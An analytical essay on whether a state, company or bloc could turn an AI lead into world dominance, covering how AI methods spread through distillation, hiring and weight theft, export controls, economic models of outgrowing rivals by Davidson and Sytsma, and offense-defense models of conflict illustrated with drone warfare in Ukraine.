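AI companies have always learned from each other's published research. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading American companies now publish much less about their best methods, but DeepSeek published a description of how it trained R1 that other developers could learn from.

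Rivals can also discover a method independently, and knowing that one exists helps them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. This is imperfect evidence of independent discovery, because US officials accuse DeepSeek of copying from American models.

Companies can gain unpublished know-how, such as which experiments failed, by hiring a rival's staff. Skilled people move between AI companies much as gunmakers once left one prince to work for another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it was one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. But if AI agents come to do most of the research, fewer people will know the methods firsthand, and a rival will gain less by hiring them.

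Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires no insider. A rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, sometimes including the reasoning. By Willison's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens of output, so ten billion tokens would cost $200,000 at list price, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

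In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on access from China. It calls distillation the core of their strategy, and advises American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

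The dates in the advisory cannot all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, well after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but both releases would still fall after the copying period they give.

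The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to evading access limits and terms of use. It also says copying on this scale lets the Chinese companies develop models much faster and more cheaply.

Calling distillation the core of their strategy probably overstates its part in narrowing the gap. The advisory claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3. That is enough time for the late stages of training but far too little to build a model of that size from the start. K3 also beat Fable 5 at building web pages, which is hard to do by imitation alone, though a model trained on the outputs of several others might manage it. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. If the prices reflect costs, DeepSeek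 must have done some good engineering of its own, because it could not have learned how to run a model cheaply from another model's answers.

The Decoder points to K3's weakness at hacking as a sign of distillation. American companies put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so a company copying their outputs would collect few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot may just have trained K3 less on hacking. To settle the question, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the American models' outputs and once without.

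Copied abilities also spread beyond chatbots. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which researchers used outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defense.

Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from doing this. They put the companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means security against the best-resourced states, and they do not expect the problem to be fixed quickly. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes. A thief could copy it in under seven hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company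 limited the data leaving its building to ten gigabytes a day, the theft would take 300 days, giving guards much more time to notice.

Stolen model weights are useful sooner than stolen blueprints. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model within days. But the thief gets only the model it took, while the leader keeps developing better ones. A state that stole the best model once a year and did no research of its own would be six months behind on average.

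A rival can also buy chips or rent time on chips in someone else's data center. Learning to make them at home takes longer, because buying a chip doesn't teach a country how to manufacture one.

### What slows the spread

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules many times. Chinese models have still come within months of the best American ones on general tests. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation is one reason, because it lets Chinese developers draw on abilities that American companies used their own computing power to create. Another possible reason is that developers can build on their existing models. According to Franzen, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further instead of training a new model from scratch.

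Export controls probably do more to limit how much AI a country can use than how good its models are. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many copies. If the copies do research, design weapons or operate drones, that difference could matter more than a few points on a capability index. Models that need less computing power let a country run more copies on the same chips, so the disadvantage is smaller than the gap in chips.

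Concentrated production makes such controls possible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A new chip plant also takes years to build, so a lead in hardware is harder to copy than a lead in software. But no government controls the whole supply chain. To cut off a rival, the United States needs the cooperation of foreign firms and governments, which could also withhold supplies from the United States.

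Secrecy can give one developer a lead even if the others combined discover more. Suppose ten developers each make ten different discoveries a month, and nine publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, the tenth has its own 120 discoveries plus the 1,080 that the others published, while each of the others has only the 1,080. If the others rediscover half of its secrets, its lead falls from 120 discoveries to 60.

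A developer that keeps its methods secret still needs money for chips, which it can earn by selling access to its model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also expects closed companies to benefit from training directly on feedback from their users. But any customer could distill the model by training another one on its outputs. The developer can protect its best model from this by using it only for its own research and selling an older one, although rivals may still steal the best model. If the best model is kept private, outsiders would see only the gap between the public models and could miss most of the lead.

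### How a lag in months becomes a gap in capability

The same lag leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. If a measure of capability, such as the amount of research a developer's AI can do on a fixed number of chips, doubles every *T* months, a rival that follows the same path *L* months later is behind by a factor of 2^(L/T). A six-month lag puts the rival behind by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

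| Doubling time | Gap at a lag of 3 months | Gap at a lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

If the doubling time falls from six months to one, a rival that stays exactly six months behind may seem to be keeping up while the gap grows from 2 times to 64. The gap can grow even if the rival catches up somewhat. If the rival cuts its lag to three months over the same period, the gap still grows from 2 times to 8.

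At a one-month doubling time, the rival would have to cut its lag to one month to hold the gap at 2 times. Copying takes time because the copier has to collect outputs, train on them and test the result. Moonshot had at most 37 days to do this with Fable 5, and even a 37-day lag would mean a gap of 2.3 times. Better AI would speed up some of these steps for the rival too, so the lag might shrink, but it would have to shrink as fast as the doubling time does, which would be especially hard during an intelligence explosion.

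CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves 1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 11 percent of the time. If progress on this scale became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would double to 920 points. The leader would then solve 61 percent of the time a task that its rival solves 1 percent of the time.

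Published indexes make it hard to tell whether the gap is widening. Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, and its later figures are four months and 8 points. But the earlier 7 points was similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in the later data. The value of a point has changed, so the 7-point and 8-point gaps cannot be compared directly.

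Differences in hardware multiply the gap. With a three-month doubling time, a rival three months behind gets half as much work out of each chip. If it also has only a fifth as many chips, its AI can do a tenth as much. It is far from clear that this gap would be enough for world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small step in capability would ever give one side complete control, and suggest that the leader might have to be at level 30 while its competitors were at level 15. If each level were one doubling, that lead would take seven and a half years to build at a six-month doubling time, much longer than any lag in the table of measurements. At a one-month doubling time, it would take 15 months.

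## Whether an early lead grows into economic dominance

A lead of a few months in AI would matter much more if the leader could use it to build something that rivals cannot copy in months, such as a far larger economy. In the extreme case, the leader would have what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state could have this advantage and never use it. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary growth could give a leader this advantage without a sudden breakthrough.

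### Gradual progress and the length of a lead

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project might get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI developed gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast. Many researchers had expected rivals to keep each other in check in that case. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) restates the argument in steps. Since the Industrial Revolution, a power thirty years technologically ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If progress becomes ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of three years, or even four months, should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a company might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

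The thirty-year figure is a guess, because no country has ever been that far ahead of all the others. As an example, Kokotajlo said that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. But its tanks and aircraft might soon have run out of fuel and spare parts, and the industries of 1910 could not have supplied enough of either. The example also starts with a great power, whereas a company with a hundred-thousandth of the world's output would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest of the world.

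Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake in the argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 discoveries that nobody else has, and its rivals make 100 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the same 300 discoveries give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead. Unless the leader made a large share of all discoveries itself, keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

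Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo had started from, objected that a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its competitors and can buy fewer chips. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war. Kokotajlo thinks a company might not need to win a war, because it could gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion. He estimates that a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get a decisive advantage, but he gives no calculation.

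### One economy outgrowing the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, considers a leading country that does nothing but grow its economy. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But Davidson expects larger economies to grow faster once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

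The essay illustrates the idea with this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

In this formula, an economy's growth rate equals a constant, k, times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If output starts at Y₀, it becomes infinite when k·Y₀·t reaches 1, where t is the time in years. No real economy can have infinite output, so the formula is useful only before then.

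Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/1,800. The larger one would reach infinity in year 30.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 20 | 180 | 72 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 360 | 90 | 4 |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 16 |

The smaller economy reaches 60 in year 15. It follows the same path as the larger one, 15 years late, so the ratio between them rises as growth speeds up, as it does with a fixed lag in AI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has modeled the same effect for poor countries that adopt AI late. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be without it.

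Growth must eventually stop, though, and then the follower catches up. If neither economy in the example can grow beyond 1,800, the larger one stops in year 29 and the smaller one in year 44. The ratio between them falls from 16 to 5 by year 40, and then to 1. The leader has 15 years to turn its size into a more lasting advantage. Davidson accepts that the lead would be temporary unless the leader used it to claim new resources, above all in space.

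### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

The formula models each economy in isolation, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If the other countries traded with each other, they would form a bloc with 75 percent, which under the formula would initially grow three times as fast as the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

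He sees two ways for an early lead to grow into economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If AI made American output grow eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73 percent of world output, and China could reach two-thirds in the same way. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from very little, took 400 years, and still had only 8 percent at the end.

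An alliance could become economically dominant sooner than a single country. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output, and if any one of the six left, the bloc's share would fall below half. Even if the bloc came to far outproduce the rest of the world, it would have many governments, so it would not be a singleton unless its members merged or one came to rule the others.

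No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce advanced chips again. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would then keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. It might also get better terms of trade by threatening to stop, or withdraw from trade gradually. Davidson argues that once economies double in weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would be a minor sacrifice for dominance.

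This assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. In the two-economy example, the larger economy loses its whole lead if the break cuts its output by a third and leaves the other's unchanged. Equal losses also delay explosive growth. By the formula, cutting output to a third of its previous level triples the wait from 30 years to 90.

The members of a successful bloc would also have to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world's output. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Five more rounds would leave only two people. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to take part in the first round. But Davidson doubts this worry would stop a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway, or a bloc that shared an ideology such as democracy.

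### Whether copying could keep up

Davidson finds copying by rivals the hardest objection to answer. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while countries behind it can adopt what already exists, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI companies have copied each other's methods within months. Machines are no easier to protect, since a foreign competitor can buy a robot and take it apart.

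The leader's own companies would help the technology spread. If the United States led in AI, it would have a lot of expertise to sell, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. American companies could earn a lot by having their AI show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Each such deal might benefit both companies while lowering America's share of future output, because other Germans would learn how to make the product, and the company making the sale has no reason to care about that loss.

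Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology, including by refusing many sales that would make it richer. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it.

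*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) finds that over the past two centuries, poor and rich countries have become more alike in how soon they adopt new technologies but less alike in how intensively they use them. It attributes the widening of the income gap in the twentieth century to this difference in use. A rival could likewise obtain good AI quickly and still fall behind by using it less. But the income gap was between rich countries and poor ones, and it did not leave one rich country far ahead of all the others.

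Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying because he expected people to keep copying at human speed. Suppose engineers need two years to reverse-engineer and reproduce a foreign product. If AI makes the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, the leader will have made 200 years of ordinary progress by the time the engineers finish, and the copy will be useless. Spies would also have few people left to recruit if AI were doing the research.

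Davidson replied that the followers would have AI as well. If their AI copies the leader's work ten times as fast as people do, it finishes in about ten weeks, during which the leader makes 20 years' worth of progress. If it copies 100 times as fast, it finishes in a week and the leader makes two years' worth, the same as when everyone worked at human speed.

The disagreement is mostly about how far behind the followers' AI would be, and for how long. Davidson granted that during a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who each think four times as fast. Copying could well be too slow then. But software improvements would eventually run out, and the followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. To outgrow them, the leader would need an overwhelming advantage in factories and robots before then.

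A single company would find it very hard to turn an early lead into economic dominance before its rivals caught up. Davidson puts the world's stock of machines, buildings and other physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and had a nine-month lead would have to double its stock every month to own more than everyone else combined. With the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects soon after AI can do all human work, it would end up with $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start after the software explosion, when AI would be better at designing robots, which makes monthly doubling more plausible. A country that already had a quarter of the world's capital would need fewer than two doublings to overtake all other countries combined if their capital didn't grow.

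### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's formula does not include copying, so a lead always grows. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models a lead that can grow or shrink. The study defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. This is a weaker condition than a decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer country may still be unable to make others obey.

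The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they use it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it on (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. These equations give the rate of change of each gap per year:

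- Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades. Each λ determines how a gap changes on its own. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader or otherwise catches up. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, as in an intelligence explosion.

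The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn from seeing their AI in use (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware holds back use (τ). The income gap, y, depends on the other gaps and on how quickly investment responds. If the leader's technology is twice as good and twice as widely used, and the leader has enough hardware, its income is four times the follower's when investment responds quickly. When investment responds slowly, the leader's income is at first only about 2.6 times the follower's, and it approaches four times as the leader builds up capital.

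After the head start fades, the lead grows or shrinks depending on how strong these connections are. When hardware is plentiful, it shrinks if two conditions hold. First, the technology and usage gaps must on balance tend to close when left alone (λx + λz < 0). Second, this tendency must outweigh the feedback between the gaps (λx·λz > β·ρ). For example, if each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, λx·λz is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2. Wider use then improves the technology, and better technology widens its use, faster than the follower can catch up, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

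When hardware is scarce, the leader can still extend its lead by spending its extra income on chips and data centers. It can then run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The lead grows through this loop if β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). For example, if the technology gap would otherwise shrink by 10 percent a year (λx = 0.1) and the hardware gap by 20 percent (λh = 0.2), and μ is 0.05, the lead grows when β is above 0.5. A chip shortage may therefore protect the leader, because the follower has less money to overcome it.

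### Results of the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most of the terms and simulated 20 years in each run. The lead was the kind that shrinks in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. A leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware with a tenth of its own.

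Longer head starts led to more hundredfold gaps but hardly changed the share of runs in which the lead shrank, because whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the lead's size.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology, with a positive λx. Among the other 82 runs, 80 depended on the leader's investment in hardware and two on the development flywheel. In a shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

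Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and limits its access to chips and other hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

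| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helped most in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower began soon enough. The figures without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs.

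A real follower might find denial much harder than the model suggests. It would have to restrict the supplies of a rival five times as rich, and that rival might control those supplies itself. If the United States were the leader, for instance, China could not cut it off from TSMC's chips by refusing to sell them.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The shares of runs are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose wide ranges of values to explore what could happen and made no claim about how likely each value is. For example, Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the possible values were positive, and in this model every positive value makes the lead grow.

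Readers can reweight the results with their own estimate of how likely technology is to be self-reinforcing (a positive λx). About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or about 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 percent. If Sytsma's other assumptions are kept, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology will be self-reinforcing would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent, and someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance would put it at about 42 percent.

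The strength of the feedback also matters. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 10 percent better, and only λx affects the gap. If λx is 0.1, the leader's technology will be about twice as good as the follower's after 20 years. If λx is 0.5, it will be more than a million times as good after 10 years.

Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.5 on Eth and Davidson's work on a software intelligence explosion. In the calculation, AI makes software progress four times as fast, half of this progress matters for technology in general, and a quarter of the speedup lasts as an advantage over the follower. The leader's technology then improves by about 0.5 a year more than the follower's on the logarithmic scale. A constant difference would add the same amount to the gap each year, but in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so the yearly addition keeps growing. A steady 0.5 a year could also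 produce a hundredfold gap, but it would take about nine years, and software might reach its limits before then.

The choice of range also largely explains why late denial so rarely stopped a self-reinforcing lead. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make a positive value negative only if that value was below 0.06. This is true of 12 percent of the positive range, and strong denial succeeded in 11.5 percent of the runs. The corresponding figures are 8 and 6.2 percent for medium denial, and 4 and 3.0 percent for weak denial. The policies mostly failed because they were small compared with the feedback they had to overcome, and a policy that slowed the leader's research more would have worked more often.

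As long as hardware is plentiful, the model's parameter ranges make the lead likely to grow even without self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma had no historical data for β and ρ and drew both from 0 to 1. The technology and usage gaps can close at rates of at most 0.30 and 0.36, whose product is 0.108. The product of β and ρ exceeds 0.108 in about 65 percent of random draws, so the lead would usually grow even if followers copied as fast as the model allows.

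In 16 to 38 percent of the runs, the lead was growing but did not reach a hundredfold within 20 years. On average, the leader in these runs ended up only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Growing about 1.3 percentage points faster each year is enough to produce that gap, and such differences are common between countries today. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep growing if nothing changed, but a follower that is only this far behind after two decades still has plenty of ways to respond.

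Some of the model's simplifications make large gaps more likely. It sets no upper limit on a gap, and followers copy no faster as they fall further behind, even though they have more to copy. Sytsma notes that faster copying at large gaps could keep the gap finite, though very large, instead of letting it grow forever. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor. If AI and people each did half the work, 10 percent more AI would add only about 5 percent to the effective workforce, and a lead in using AI would raise income more slowly.

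The model also has only two blocs, so the follower has no third countries to trade or ally with. Davidson expects such trade and alliances to let the rest of the world keep up with a leader that has less than half of world output. As Sytsma points out, the model also measures income rather than military power. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still be able to defend itself, depending on what weapons cost and whether they favor attack.

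## Whether new weapons favor large forces, defenders or small groups

A leader with a hundred times its rival's income could buy far more weapons, but how much they would help depends on what they do. Arguments about singletons often conflate three properties of a weapon. A weapon favors large forces if a somewhat larger force wins much more than its proportional share. It favors attackers if taking something costs less than protecting it. It may also be cheap and simple enough for a small group to use.

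A weapon can favor large or small forces, and attackers or defenders, in any combination. The heavy guns of 1450 favored large forces and attackers. The expensive Italian fortresses built in response also favored large forces, but they helped defenders. A would-be world ruler gains most from weapons that favor large forces and attackers and that nobody else can afford.

### How much a larger force wins

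The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, modeled rivals who split their resources between production and fighting, with no authority above them. If two rivals have forces F1 and F2, the ratio of their winnings is (F1/F2)^m, where m is an exponent Hirshleifer called decisiveness. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, applied the same idea to strikes, lawsuits and crime.

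Suppose the two sides have forces of 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. At m = 0.5, the sides split the winnings 1.22 to 1, so the stronger side gets 55 percent. At m = 1, it gets 60 percent, the same as its share of the total force. At m = 3, the split is 3.4 to 1, and the stronger side gets 77 percent of the winnings.

Each side also uses its winnings to fight the next round. If both sides always devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, the stronger side's share changes as follows.

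| Decisiveness (m) | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% | 97% | 99.998% |

Hirshleifer found that several powers can coexist only if decisiveness is low enough, because the weaker side recovers when decisiveness is below 1, but any difference grows until one side has nearly everything when it is above 1.

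Coexistence also requires each power to earn enough to survive. In the simplest version of the model, each of two equal powers does best by spending m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting. That is a third at m = 0.5, 82 percent at m = 0.9 and everything at m = 1. If each needs a quarter of its resources to stay alive, coexistence fails once m exceeds about 0.86.

Hirshleifer treated each power as a single decision-maker, but Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, let the members of each group decide how hard to fight, which tempts them to leave the fighting to others. In Hausken's model, production and fighting stayed in balance even when m was above 1, but the balance became easier to upset as m rose. An army of machines that never shirked would be closer to Hirshleifer's case.

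*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) uses the same formula for the chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. If a ruler with 60 units of resources attacks one with 40, the attacker can expect to end up with 77 at m = 3 but only 55 at m = 0.5, so it should attack in the first case and not in the second. When there are at least three kingdoms and m is above 1, every ruler keeps attacking until only one is left. Even weak rulers attack, because waiting would let some neighbor grow too strong to beat. When m is below 1, peace among several kingdoms is possible but not guaranteed.

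In this basic model, war destroys nothing. If it destroyed more than 22 percent of the two rulers' combined resources, the ruler with 60 would no longer gain by attacking at m = 3. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that.

Alliances would also change the result. Suppose a leader has 40 and three rivals have 20 each. At m = 3, the leader has an 84 percent chance of beating all three one after another. If the rivals join forces, its chance falls to 23 percent. Decisive weapons thus make a leader more dangerous but also give its rivals a stronger reason to unite early.

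Low decisiveness would not save a rival that had fallen very far behind. With a hundred times the force, a leader would win 91 percent even at m = 0.5. But this assumes both sides' spending counts equally, and a defender's spending often counts for more.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Military writers often describe the offense–defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if the weapons stay the same. They expect growing investment in many kinds of conflict to favor attackers at first and defenders later.

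In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of, for example, ten points along a front. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's force there, and at most one unit of force is useful at each point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly.

If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses two tenths of its force, and 0.8 units get through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. With four units each, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender now has half a unit at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed through Belgium in 1940. They think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice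 as much.

In this model, five units stop an attacker of any size, since no more than one unit can fight at each point. That would greatly help a small country resist a would-be world ruler, but the model covers only a single battle without reinforcements. A much richer attacker, such as one with a hundred times the defender's income, could keep sending new forces until the defender ran out of troops.

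The same pattern appears in the search for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the people responsible for the software do not. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The table shows how many flaws only the attacker will know about. Its last column gives the number the attacker has to find to expect one that the defender missed.

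| Flaws each side finds | Known only to the attacker | Finds needed for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

The defender's position improves once it has found more than half the flaws, but defense becomes less work than attack only when the search is almost complete. A defender that has found 90 flaws has done nine times as much work as an attacker that needs only ten.

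If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But the model leaves out any new flaws that programmers add during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would clearly favor defense in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

Missile defense doesn't follow this pattern, because doubling both sides' stocks doubles the damage. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, or 200 out of a thousand. Enough interceptors could in theory form a wall around the target, but they would get in each other's way.

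Drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favor the defender. Their paper came out before any army had fought with drones on a large scale.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's military credits its attack drones with 302,000 Russian casualties between the start of 2026 and late October, or about a thousand a day, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said drones killed or seriously injured more than 30,000 Russian troops in July, a similar rate, according to *Over 30,000 Russian military casualties from Ukrainian drones in July* (Brest, 2026). Both counts come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in reporting high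 numbers, so they do not confirm each other.

Drones that can kill almost anything in the open make it dangerous to gather troops for an attack. In the invasion model, this lowers the limit on how much force can gather at one point. If the limit falls from one unit to half a unit, the defender needs only 2.5 units to hold the whole front instead of five. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) similarly argues that massing forces under modern firepower exposes them to destruction, which makes breakthroughs against a prepared defense very hard.

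Long-range drones, which fly over the front to strike cities and power stations, have been harder to stop. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated its air attacks with both ordinary and jet-powered models while Ukraine developed drones to intercept them. By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of the jet-powered ones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If that rate held, 45 of every 100 would get through, so Russia could get more through by launching more. Zelensky said captured documents showed that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) in 2027.

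Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save $25,000* that stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the method. Stopping a thousand would therefore cost between $2 million and $4 billion. An attacker could bankrupt a defender who had only expensive missiles. Cheap interceptor drones could give the defender the cost advantage instead, as long as they hit their targets often enough.

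Drones thus favor defense on the ground and, so far, attack from the air. The ground matters more to whether a singleton could form, because long-range strikes can wreck a country without making it surrender. Drones have helped Ukraine resist a much larger country, and resistance of that kind would hinder anyone trying to rule the world.

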